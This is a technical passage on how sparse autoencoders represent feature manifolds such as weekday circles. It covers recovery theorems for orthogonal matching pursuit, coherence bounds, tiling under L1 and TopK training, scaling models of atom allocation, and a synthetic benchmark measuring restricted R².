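Bhalla and colleagues assume that an idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, computes the codes, so that they can separate the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder. *Analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit using the Restricted Isometry Property* (Davenport and Wakin, 2009) describes it as the canonical greedy algorithm for sparse approximation. The procedure starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part not yet explained, and picks the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest in absolute value. It then refits the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the resulting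 approximation from the activation to get a new residual, and repeats. The coefficients may be negative.

The procedure goes wrong if it picks an atom from outside the right group. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, found a condition that prevents this. Take any outside atom $\psi$ and approximate it as closely as possible by a combination of the $k$ atoms in the group, with coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_k$. If

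$$|c_1| + \dots + |c_k| < 1$$

for every outside atom, then at each step some atom in the group matches the residual better than any atom outside it. At coherence $\mu$, this sum is at most $k\mu/(1-(k-1)\mu)$, which is below 1 exactly when $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.

The threshold cannot be relaxed in general. For $k = 2$, take four unit vectors that point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. Each pair has a cosine of −1/3, so the coherence is exactly 1/3. The four vectors sum to zero, so $D_1 + D_2 = -D_3 - D_4$, and no algorithm can determine which pair produced this point. Requiring nonnegative coefficients would resolve this case, but Tropp's theory doesn't assume them.

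The rest of the proof shows that a code with low error has to rely on the spanning atoms. Let $c^\star$ be the coefficients that express a point exactly in terms of those $k$ atoms, let $z$ be the code, and let $\delta = z - c^\star$. The two codes reconstruct nearly the same point, so $\sum_i \delta_i D_i$ has length at most $\lambda$. Suppose $z$ also uses at most $k$ atoms. Then $\delta$ involves at most $2k$ atoms, and expanding the square gives

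$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \delta_i D_i \Big\rVert^2 \ge \big(1 - (2k-1)\mu\big) \sum_i \delta_i^2 .$$

When $\mu$ is below the threshold, the factor on the right is positive, so a short sum forces the differences themselves to be small. The coefficients on atoms outside the group are therefore small too, and dropping them does little damage. Working out the constant gives

$$\varepsilon \le \lambda\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{k}{1-(2k-1)\mu}}\right).$$

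For a circle, the precision is at worst $3.2\lambda$ when the coherence is 0.2 and $15\lambda$ when it is 0.33.

This version of the argument requires a sparse code, whereas the published proof applies its inequality to any code with low error. The published proof cites a theorem from Tropp's *Just Relax* (2006), but that theorem covers only the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all codes within a given error. Other accurate codes can differ greatly from that one, because when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, some combinations of atoms sum to zero, and adding one of these changes the code but not the reconstruction.

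The conclusion holds for orthogonal matching pursuit. If a point lies exactly in the span, it picks only atoms from the group and reaches zero error within $k$ steps, so the third premise isn't needed. For points slightly off the span, *Just Relax* gives a similar guarantee under the slightly stricter condition $\mu < 1/(2k)$.

### Where the premises can fail

The theorem assumes that the spanning atoms exist and does not show that training will find them. Experiments with known sparse codes in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggest that this gap is serious. In settings where theory guarantees exact recovery, a method that solved iteratively for each input's code came close to a perfect score for matching the true codes, while sparse autoencoders levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5. The iterative method still did worse with the autoencoder's dictionary than with a dictionary learned using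 that method, so the main fault was in the autoencoder's atoms. These experiments tested recovery of sparse codes in general, not of manifolds, but the theorem leaves out the same difficulty by assuming a suitable dictionary.

The encoder can also lose accuracy because it computes all its coefficients in a single pass, whereas orthogonal matching pursuit checks what remains unexplained after choosing each atom. This loss is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal sparse code for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a one-layer encoder cannot recover every sparse code when there are more atoms than dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes*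 (2025) gives the intuition that a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity is not complex enough to undo the compression.

The proof covers the worst case, so a one-pass encoder may still recover most of the codes that occur in practice. For a single manifold with perpendicular atoms, the inner product $x \cdot D_i$ is already the right coefficient. Errors arise when other active concepts have atoms that overlap with $D_i$.

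Those other concepts are also a problem for the theorem, which considers one manifold by itself. If the correct code for a whole activation uses 64 atoms, the same guarantee requires a coherence below 1/127, or about 0.008. Tropp gives a lower limit for the coherence of any dictionary with $N$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$. For 32,768 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is 0.0146, so no dictionary of that size can meet the requirement. Even for a dictionary that reached the limit, the guarantee would only cover codes of at most 34 atoms.

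Typical cases are much easier than the worst case. The formula in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* implies that, for suitably random dictionaries, about 800 dimensions are enough for 64 active atoms out of 32,768. But the atoms of a trained dictionary are not random directions, especially where several of them cover the same manifold.

Tiling breaks the coherence premise. In the seven-atom weekday dictionary, the Saturday and Sunday atoms are less than six degrees apart, so the coherence is 0.995. But a circle requires coherence below 0.333, and more tiles would bring it closer to 1. Tropp calls coherence a "blunt instrument" because it depends only on the most similar pair of atoms, which may have nothing to do with the manifold. His condition on the outside atoms is fairer, since it depends only on how they relate to the chosen group.

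Tropp's condition also fails if the dictionary contains both a spanning group and a tile in the same subspace. Such a tile is a combination of the group's atoms, $\psi = c_1D_1 + \dots + c_kD_k$. Since all the atoms have length 1, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at least 1. If the dictionary has two atoms that span the weekday plane and a third that points at Tuesday, even orthogonal matching pursuit, the idealised procedure, reconstructs Tuesday with the third atom alone instead of the two spanning atoms.

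The tiles would be less similar if the curve bent through many dimensions, as Olah suspects curves in real models do. Tropp gives an example in which neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.2, atoms two steps apart have a cosine of 0.04, and so on. Orthogonal matching pursuit can recover any finite combination of these atoms. But such a curve has a large embedding dimension, so no small group of atoms would span it.

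### Offsets and signs

Bhalla and colleagues begin their proof by absorbing the manifold's offset into the decoder's bias, a fixed vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. This works for one manifold that is always present. But in a language model, some inputs mention a weekday, some a year, some both, and most neither. A bias that included the weekday circle's offset would also add it to the reconstructions of inputs that don't mention a weekday, and other atoms would have to cancel it.

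Either the manifold's atoms or separate ones must therefore represent the offset. If the offset points out of the circle's plane, the points span three dimensions instead of two, so three atoms are necessary and the coherence bound tightens from 1/3 to 1/5. This looks like the case for the weekday cluster in GPT-2, whose circle lies outside the first principal component.

Moving the origin also affects the signs of the coefficients. Two perpendicular atoms span the plane of a circle centered at the origin, but representing the whole circle requires signed coefficients, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. With non-negative coefficients, the atoms cover only the quarter of the circle between them. Changing the angle between the atoms doesn't help, because every non-negative combination of $D_1$ and $D_2$ has a non-negative inner product with $D_1 + D_2$ and so can't represent points on the opposite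 side of the circle.

If the circle is centred on the origin, or on the shared bias, a non-negative code needs at least three atoms in the circle's plane. These can point 120 degrees apart. Each point on the circle then lies between two atoms and needs only those two, so each atom is active over two thirds of the circle. But the coherence of these atoms is 1/2, the lowest possible for three atoms in one plane. This exceeds the bound of 1/3, so the coherence premise rules out the three in-plane atoms.

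An offset out of the plane makes a non-negative code easier. Take three perpendicular atoms $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$, and the diagonal that makes equal angles with them. Place a circle of radius 1 at right angles to this diagonal, with its centre on the diagonal at distance $\sqrt2$ from the origin. The centre contributes $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.816$ to each coefficient. Seen along the diagonal, the three atoms point 120 degrees apart, and the part of each that lies parallel to the circle's plane also has length 0.816. The coefficients are therefore

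$$z_j(\theta) = 0.816\,\big(1 + \cos(\theta - \varphi_j)\big), \qquad \varphi_j = 0^\circ,\ 120^\circ,\ 240^\circ .$$

They range from 0 to 1.633 and are never negative. If the seven weekdays lie at equal angles and Monday is at 0 degrees, the code is:

| Day | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.63 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Tuesday | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.01 |
| Wednesday | 0.63 | 1.60 | 0.22 |
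| Thursday | 0.08 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| Friday | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Saturday | 0.63 | 0.22 | 1.60 |
| Sunday | 1.33 | 0.01 | 1.11 |

The same three atoms reconstruct every day exactly, as well as any points between days that the model uses. If the weekday signal becomes stronger or weaker, all three coefficients scale in proportion, so the same atoms still work. Because the atoms are perpendicular, a one-pass encoder can compute the coefficients exactly when no other concept interferes.

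The distance $\sqrt2$ is the smallest that works with perpendicular atoms. If the circle is closer to the origin, the atoms have to spread further apart to keep the coefficients non-negative, and their cosines become negative. For three symmetrically placed atoms, the cosines reach −1/5, the limit for $k = 3$, when the circle's centre is exactly one radius from the origin. Non-negative codes can therefore capture the circle within the coherence bound as long as its centre is more than one radius from the origin. However, they use three active atoms for every weekday, where a dictionary of tiles would use one.

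## Why training spreads a manifold over many atoms

Three perpendicular atoms can reconstruct a whole circle of weekdays without error, but the training loss does not reward an autoencoder for using the same atoms at every point. Many atoms that each cover a small part of the circle can achieve a lower loss.

### What each code costs

On the circle captured by three atoms, every point lies at distance √3 ≈ 1.73 from the origin, and its coefficients add up to 2.45. All three atoms are active except at three isolated points, where one coefficient is zero. If the dictionary instead has one atom pointing at each weekday, a single atom with a coefficient of 1.73 reconstructs each day, again with zero error. An L1 penalty is therefore 41 per cent higher for the three-atom code, and a penalty on the number of active atoms is three times as high.

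No code can reconstruct these points exactly with a coefficient sum below 1.73. Since every atom has length one and no coefficient is negative, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i D_i \Big\rVert \le \sum_i z_i ,$$

and the two sides are equal only when every active atom points exactly at $x$. An L1 penalty thus favours atoms that point straight at the data, and on this circle every point has its own direction.

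One atom per weekday is less accurate if the model also uses points between the days. The table compares the options for seven equally spaced atoms on the same circle, which has a variance of 1. The figures come from the geometry alone, not from a trained autoencoder, and the last two rows use the coefficients that minimize the error.

| Code | Active atoms | Sum of coefficients | Squared error |
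|---|---|---|---|
| Three spanning atoms, any weekday | 3 | 2.45 | 0 |
| Seven atoms, at a weekday | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Seven atoms, midway between two days, nearest atom only | 1 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| Seven atoms, midway between two days, both neighbours | 2 | 1.79 | 0.007 |

When only the nearest atom is active, the error is 19 per cent of the circle's variance at the midpoint and averages about 7 per cent around the circle. When both neighbours are active, the error almost disappears and the sum of coefficients stays far below 2.45. Under an L1 penalty, the seven atoms then give a lower loss than the three, even at the midpoint, as long as $\lambda$ is above about 0.01. If the model uses only seven discrete states, as the experiments with spokes suggest, the midpoints do not matter and using one atom per day loses no accuracy.

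The advantage also depends on where the circle lies. If it lies three radii from the origin instead of √2, the best three symmetric atoms give an L1 penalty only 14 per cent above the minimum. However, the cosine between any two of them is 0.54, well above the limit of 1/5 in the recovery theorem.

TopK limits how many atoms can be active on a token but does not penalise their coefficients, so each extra atom used for one concept leaves one fewer for the others. If the limit is 64, the autoencoder can use three atoms to reconstruct the weekday without error, or use one and leave the other two for other concepts. Training favours the single atom if those two reduce the error on other concepts by more than the error on the weekday increases.

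Engels and colleagues made the general argument before anyone had trained autoencoders on such circles in isolation. If a dictionary has only two atoms that span an irreducible two-dimensional feature, both must be active to reconstruct it, because otherwise the feature would be a mixture. A sparsity penalty discourages this, so they expect the dictionary to learn many atoms in the same plane. Their argument explains why a large dictionary would tile a manifold, but not how many atoms it would use to do so when it must also represent other concepts.

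### Adding atoms to a circle

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1 around the origin. With four atoms, each was active on a wide arc. With eight and then 24, the arcs narrowed and the loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only once there were dozens of atoms.

The size of the gain is easy to estimate. Suppose that the two atoms on either side of a point reconstruct it exactly. The sum of their coefficients, averaged round the circle, is

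$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

for $n$ equally spaced atoms. This is 1.27 for four atoms, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24, and the minimum is 1. Most of the benefit comes from the first few additions, but the gain never quite reaches zero. For large $n$, the excess over the minimum shrinks as $n^{-2}$, so doubling the number of atoms divides it by about four.

When an autoencoder is trained only on a circle, there is nothing else for its spare atoms to represent. When it is trained on language model activations, each spare atom could represent something else. Michaud and colleagues worry that an autoencoder might keep refining its representation of common manifolds while rarer concepts remain missing from the dictionary.

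### Dividing atoms among concepts

To study this competition, they adapted a model from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). Brill asked why the errors of neural networks fall as a power of their size. He treated the data as many separate clusters, a few large and most small, and assumed that a network has a limited number of units of capacity to divide among them. If $n$ units approximate a function on a cluster of intrinsic dimension $D$, the error falls as $n^{-c/D}$, where $c$ is at least 2 if the approximation is piecewise constant and at least 4 if it is piecewise linear. The best network puts each new unit where it reduces the loss most, so the first units all go to the largest cluster.

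Michaud and colleagues replace the clusters with concepts and the units of capacity with atoms. Concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the lowest loss, including the sparsity penalty, that $n_i$ atoms can achieve on it. The task is then to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

The total loss splits into separate terms like this only if each atom responds to one concept and lies in that concept's subspace, and the subspaces are perpendicular to one another. The penalties then add up, and by Pythagoras' theorem so do the squared errors. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate these assumptions. Concepts overlap, and in feature absorption an atom for a narrow concept takes over some of the inputs that belong to a broader one.

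Suppose first that every concept is either present or absent. One atom reduces a concept's loss from 1 to $\lambda$, and a second atom does not reduce it further. The best dictionary therefore has one atom for each of the $N$ most common concepts, and a larger dictionary always represents proportionally more of them. If the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss beyond the sparsity penalty falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

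For manifolds, they assume that each concept's loss falls gradually, as $L_i(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more atom must save the same amount wherever it goes, because otherwise moving an atom from one concept to another would lower the loss. The saving from an extra atom on concept $i$ is $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting this equal to a constant for every concept gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

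The dictionary covers concepts down to the one whose share is about one atom. Let $D(N)$ be the number of concepts covered, which Michaud and colleagues call the features discovered. Since $n_i = \kappa i^{-\gamma}$, where $\kappa$ is the constant of proportionality, $\kappa\,D(N)^{-\gamma} \approx 1$. How $D(N)$ grows with $N$ then depends on whether the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ converges.

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a fixed number however many concepts it includes. The constant $\kappa$ therefore grows in proportion to $N$, and

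$$D(N) \propto N^{1/\gamma} = N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

The exponent is below 1, so the number of concepts found per atom falls as the dictionary grows. If $\beta > \alpha$, the sum keeps growing with the number of concepts. Solving the same two equations then gives $D(N) \approx (1-\gamma)N$, so a fixed share of the atoms goes to finding new concepts.

| | Tiling pays off quickly ($\beta > \alpha$) | Tiling pays off slowly ($\beta < \alpha$) |
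|---|---|---|
| Concepts found | $\propto N$ | $\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ |
| Total loss | $\propto N^{-\alpha}$ | $\propto N^{-\beta}$ |
| Where most new atoms go | Shared between old and new concepts | The most common manifolds |

When the loss on a manifold falls quickly as atoms are added, a few atoms remove nearly all of it, and further atoms reduce the total loss more elsewhere. A slow fall is the harmful case because adding atoms to a common manifold still reduces the loss substantially, even after thousands have been added.

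With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 1.1/1.5 ≈ 0.73, so a dictionary with ten times as many atoms finds about 5.4 times as many concepts, and one with a hundred times as many finds about 29 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the most common concept takes about 30 per cent of all atoms and the top ten take about 65 per cent. The model is better suited to growth rates than to absolute counts, because the loss $n^{-\beta}$, taken literally, equals 1 for a concept with one atom, the same as for a concept with none.

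A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's atoms. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million atoms in which only the most common concept was a manifold, with loss $n^{-\beta}$, and every other concept needed exactly one atom. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, the dictionary found only 3 million concepts.

This number comes from a trade-off between using atoms for separate concepts and using them for the manifold. An atom on the $i$-th concept saves $p_i$, and an extra atom on the manifold saves $\beta p_1 n^{-(1+\beta)}$. For $\beta = 0.1$, the two savings are equal when $i^{1.5} = n^{1.1}/0.1$. With 100 million atoms, the last concept to get an atom is then about the 3.3 millionth, and the other 97 per cent of the atoms go to the manifold. If $\beta$ were 2, the manifold would take only about 12,600 atoms.

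### How quickly tiling pays off

The circle's geometry suggests the value of 2, since the excess in the sum of coefficients falls as $n^{-2}$. On a manifold with $D$ intrinsic dimensions, the distance between neighbouring atoms shrinks only as $n^{-1/D}$, and the excess as $n^{-2/D}$, which has the form of Brill's exponent with $c = 2$. By this estimate, a common circle would not absorb most of a dictionary, but a manifold with many intrinsic dimensions might.

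Experiments by Michaud and colleagues are broadly consistent with this. They trained ReLU autoencoders with $\lambda = 0.1$ on hollow spheres of various dimensions, and on the higher-dimensional spheres the loss could keep falling up to at least 10,000 atoms. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 atoms.

This figure may be too low for the allocation model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss for a point at distance 1 from the origin cannot go below 0.0975, however many atoms there are, because even a perfectly placed atom incurs the penalty. If the slope comes from the total loss, this minimum makes it shallower. Only the loss above the minimum can affect where atoms go, and for that part the estimate $n^{-2/D}$ gives a $\beta$ of about 0.25 to 0.4.

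The results changed when signal strength varied. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, which fill a thick shell instead of a thin sphere. The loss then levelled off at about $2d$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, for both ReLU and JumpReLU. They think the autoencoders learned a basis, with one atom for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. Since concepts in real models vary in strength, they consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not disrupt scaling.

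The result is hard to explain by sparsity alone. An atom pointing at Tuesday can fit a weak Tuesday as well as a strong one by using a smaller coefficient, so narrow atoms should still lower the sparsity penalty. But the encoder also has to switch each atom on and off in the right places.

### What an encoder can switch on

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out the regions of activation space in which different encoders can activate an atom. These regions limit the shape of an atom's receptive field on a manifold.

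- In a ReLU encoder, an atom is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries, plus a bias, is positive. The boundary is flat and the region is everything on one side of it, a half-space. JumpReLU has regions of the same shape.
- In a TopK encoder, an atom is active when its score is among the $k$ largest. The boundaries depend on comparisons with other atoms, and the region is a union of pyramids that share a corner at the origin, or at the encoder's bias if it has one. Whether an atom is active then depends on direction, not on distance from that corner.
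- In SpaDE, an encoder that Hindupur and colleagues designed themselves, each atom has a reference point in activation space, and nearby points compete for the input. The regions are unions of flat-sided shapes around the reference point.

Half-spaces can tile a thin circle, because a straight line can cut off an arbitrarily narrow arc, but they cannot tile a thick ring around the origin. If an atom covers one seventh of the circle at radius 1, or 25.7 degrees on either side of its direction, the edge of its half-space is 0.90 from the origin. The atom is then active for 63 degrees on either side at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. The angle is the same at every radius only if the edge passes through the origin, in which case the atom covers half the ring. Four such atoms, two for each axis, are enough to reconstruct a plane, which matches the plateau at $2d$.

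This would explain why the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders stopped tiling. It also suggests that a TopK encoder could keep tiling, since its wedges have the same angle at any radius. Michaud and colleagues did not include TopK in these experiments.

The plateau may not apply to weekdays, even with a ReLU encoder. It was found for shells that surround the origin, whereas the weekday circle in GPT-2 is offset from the origin in a direction outside the circle's plane. If a stronger signal lengthens the whole vector, including the offset, the weekdays trace out a cone instead of a filled disc. A flat boundary through the tip of the cone can cut off a narrow slice that spans the same angle at every strength. A ReLU encoder with no bias can therefore tile the cone as finely as it can tile a thin circle.

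A ReLU encoder must magnify scores to represent a narrow arc. On a thin circle of radius 1, the coefficient has to rise from zero at the edge of the half-space to about 1 at the centre of the arc. If the arc extends 25.7 degrees on either side, the score rises by only 0.10 over that distance, so the encoder has to magnify this rise about tenfold, which also magnifies any interference from other concepts. JumpReLU avoids this because it leaves a score unchanged once it passes the threshold.

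Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect of these shapes on six clusters of points in a plane, placed 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three far clusters, so no straight line can separate it from all three. They trained autoencoders with 128 atoms and scored how well the best atoms identified a single cluster, using F1, which combines the share of an atom's activations that fall on the cluster with the share of the cluster it detects. ReLU and JumpReLU reached the maximum of 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. TopK scored moderately on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

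An encoder can therefore miss a concept that a suitable atom would represent well. In another experiment, Hindupur and colleagues used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of atoms for each cluster and explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders adjusted the number of atoms to the cluster to varying degrees.

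SpaDE's local regions become a disadvantage when several concepts occur together. Its coefficients must add up to 1, so a reconstruction is always a weighted average of the atoms, which here are points rather than just directions. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if such points cover the sums of two perpendicular manifolds, none of them lies close to either manifold alone, provided the other one stays away from the origin. Each atom then stands for a combination, such as a Tuesday in 1987. Covering every pairing of seven days with 199 years would take 1,393 such atoms, whereas an autoencoder that adds directions would need at most 206, one for each day and year. Hindupur and colleagues mostly tested SpaDE on concepts that exclude one another, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

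The shapes also leave traces in Llama-3.1-8B, where Bhalla and colleagues observed divisions by angle with TopK and by straight boundaries with L1.

### Evidence from large dictionaries

Whether manifolds absorb many atoms in practice depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues could not determine either. To estimate $\alpha$, they looked at how often atoms are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted the atoms by frequency, found slopes of −0.74 for a dictionary with about 16,000 atoms and −0.57 for one with about 32,000, and suggested an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7.

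But in their model frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ −0.26 or −0.43. Any positive $\beta$ would then exceed $\alpha$, and tiling would do little harm. The slopes are weak evidence for that conclusion too. If a hundred atoms share one common manifold, each is active on only a small part of the manifold's inputs, which makes the curve flatter than the true distribution of concepts.

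Michaud and colleagues base their other estimate of $\alpha$ on the rate at which language models improve with size, an approach they call highly speculative. It assumes that this rate reflects how common different concepts are. Published exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 would then be values of $\alpha$.

Heavy tiling should also give many atoms a neighbour with a cosine close to 1. Michaud and colleagues measured the cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the two-billion-parameter model. The cosines were much higher than for random directions, but few were close to 1. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 atoms had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one dictionary where the researchers examined these atoms, which had about 262,000 atoms in total, all of the neighbours were dead, meaning they were never active in over 250 million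 tokens.

Many of the surviving atoms in these pairs respond to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had begun to tile a manifold of digits or letters and then switched off one atom in each pair to reduce the sparsity penalty. Autoencoders trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage.

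The Gemma Scope result is evidence against dense tiling of circles and other simple curves, but it provides little evidence for or against modest tiling. On a circle around the origin, it takes about 26 atoms for neighbours to reach a cosine of 0.97. With seven atoms, one for each weekday, the cosine would be just 0.62. Manifolds with more dimensions can hold far more atoms before they become so crowded. Michaud and colleagues are unsure how ripples through further dimensions would affect scaling, and leave open which regime real autoencoders are in.

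Later work supports the idea that geometry affects how much a larger dictionary helps. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how fast the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, and compared this rate with measures of the activations' intrinsic dimension, curvature and unevenness. These measures predicted the rate in both models, including in layers left out of the fit, and explained variation that a layer's depth alone did not reliably explain.

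They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds in which dimension and curvature varied independently. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly a larger dictionary reduced the error, consistent with the $n^{-2/D}$ estimate, while curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. The evidence from Gemma is less direct because most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, so the rate at which error falls is estimated from few points. The measurements also cover all of a layer's activations together, so they can't be used to tell how many atoms went to any one concept.

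## What trained autoencoders do with synthetic manifolds, weekdays and years

The training loss encourages an autoencoder to tile a manifold, but it does not determine how many atoms a trained dictionary uses or how much they overlap. Bhalla and colleagues measured both, first on artificial manifolds they built and then on activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

### The synthetic benchmark

The benchmark has 48 manifolds, six variants each of eight shapes: line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, Möbius strips, helices, Swiss rolls (flat sheets rolled into a spiral) and tori. The researchers moved the average of every manifold to the origin and rescaled them all to the same typical size, because most of the autoencoder's atoms would otherwise go to the largest shapes. The six circles had differed only in radius, so they became six copies of one circle, and the same happened to the spheres, discs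 and segments.

The researchers then placed each manifold in a randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make a data point, they chose four of the 48 manifolds at random, took a random point from each, and added the four vectors and a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million of these sums, with nine settings for the number of active atoms, from 3 to 25, and tested them on another million. Since they knew what each manifold had contributed to every sum, they could check the manifolds one at a time.

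The 48 manifolds have 126 embedding dimensions in total: one for each segment, two for each circle or disc, four for each torus and three for each of the others. The space has 128 dimensions, so the benchmark does not quite reach superposition. The subspaces still overlap because their orientations are random. Among 126 random axes in 128 dimensions, the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about a third. This exceeds the coherence limit for every shape with three or more embedding dimensions, so the recovery theorem would give no guarantee for those shapes even if the autoencoder learned atoms along exactly these axes.

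### Restricted R²

The main measure, restricted $R^2$, tests how much of a manifold a few atoms can reconstruct. For one manifold and a chosen number of atoms $n$, the procedure is:

1. Encode the test points and keep the codes of those to which the manifold contributed.
2. Find the atom whose direction accounts for the most variance in the manifold's true contributions, remove the part that lies along this direction, and repeat until there are $n$ atoms.
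3. Set the coefficients of all other atoms to zero, leaving the encoder's own values for the chosen ones.
4. Decode the reduced codes and compare the results with the true contributions.

If $m_j$ is the manifold's contribution to test point $j$, $\hat m_j^{(n)}$ its reconstruction from $n$ atoms and $\bar m$ the average contribution, then

$$R^2(n) = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \hat m_j^{(n)} \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert m_j - \bar m \rVert^2}.$$

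Bhalla and colleagues treat a score near 1 as a sign of compact capture if $n$ equals the embedding dimension. They also report scores for up to two atoms fewer or more.

The table gives the measure for four codes of a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, with all atoms in the circle's plane. The figures follow from the geometry, assuming the best choice of atoms.

| Code | Active atoms at a point | $R^2$ with 2 atoms | $R^2$ with 4 atoms | $R^2$ with all atoms |
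|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of opposite atoms, at right angles | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four wide tiles, nearest atom only | 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Seven tiles, nearest atom only | 1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| The diluted code with 20 atoms | 9 or 10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The first code is compact, but two of its atoms keep only half of the variance because the coefficients cannot be negative. No two atoms can keep more than three quarters of the variance of a circle centred on the origin. The same restriction applies to all eight shapes in the benchmark, because every manifold is centred on the origin, the autoencoders have no bias, and the values that TopK keeps are nearly always positive. A score near 1 therefore requires at least one more atom than the embedding dimension.

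A fairly high score does not require several atoms to be active together. In the second row, four wide tiles score 0.82 although only one is active at any point.

The greedy selection in step 2 can also miss a good group. With two pairs of opposite atoms, it picks one atom, then one at right angles to it, and these two directions account for the whole circle. Their opposites add no new direction, so the selection doesn't favor them over any other atom in the dictionary. The score can therefore stay at 0.50 with four atoms, even though the two opposite pairs reconstruct the circle exactly. Such pairs are realistic, since Michaud and colleagues think their autoencoders learned them on thick shells.

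### Support size and receptive-field spread

Two further measures describe how the atoms share a manifold. Support size is the number of atoms active on at least 10 per cent of the manifold's test points. Before counting, the researchers discard the weakest tenth of each atom's activations, which might be numerical noise, and ignore atoms active on fewer than 30 points.

The 10 per cent threshold separates a manifold's own atoms from those of other manifolds in the same sum. When one manifold is present, any other given manifold is also present 6.4 per cent of the time (3 in 47), so an atom that fires only for that other manifold falls below the threshold. But the threshold also excludes atoms that each cover only a narrow part of the manifold. If 20 atoms divided a circle into equal tiles that did not overlap, each would cover 5 per cent of it, and the circle would have a support size of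 zero.

Receptive-field spread measures how much of the manifold a single atom covers. For each atom in the support, the researchers average the distance between pairs of points where it is active. They then take the median over these atoms and divide it by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. The result is near 0 if each atom is active in one small area and 1 if atoms are active everywhere. On a circle, an atom that covers one seventh of the circumference has a spread of 0.23 and one that covers half has 0.73, so even the compact code in the first row of the table does not reach 1.

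### The best budget

Restricted $R^2$ was highest near a budget of 4 and was lower at smaller and larger budgets. Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes. At the lowest budgets, atoms serve several unrelated manifolds. At intermediate budgets, a compact group of atoms spans each manifold. At high budgets, many redundant atoms are active at each point, and each atom is less specific.

The lowest regime occurs because a budget of 3, the only one below 4 in the experiment, allows fewer active atoms than there are manifolds in the sum. Either some atoms represent more than one manifold or the reconstruction omits one. The researchers call this regime shattering, although an atom shared among unrelated manifolds is not a tile of any one of them.

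It is harder to explain why capture would be best at a budget of 4. To span a manifold, a code needs about as many active atoms as the manifold has embedding dimensions. The average is 2.6 dimensions, so four manifolds need about 10.5 active atoms. A budget of 4 leaves one atom per manifold, which is enough for a line segment but not for a circle or a sphere. A high score at this budget probably comes from a few wide tiles, as in the second row of the table, rather than from atoms that jointly reconstruct each point. As the budget grows, the autoencoder spreads each point over more atoms, so any small group of atoms keeps less of the variance even if the full reconstruction improves. Bhalla and colleagues regroup atoms by which ones fire together, and this pattern is clearest at budgets of about 8 to 16, near the 10.5 needed to span all four manifolds.

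The change at high budgets is easier to interpret. A budget of 25 is more than twice what spanning codes need, and TopK does not reward an autoencoder for leaving atoms unused. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that too large a budget causes dilution, but weaker evidence that TopK autoencoders capture curved manifolds compactly at some budget.

### Nine concepts in Llama-3.1-8B

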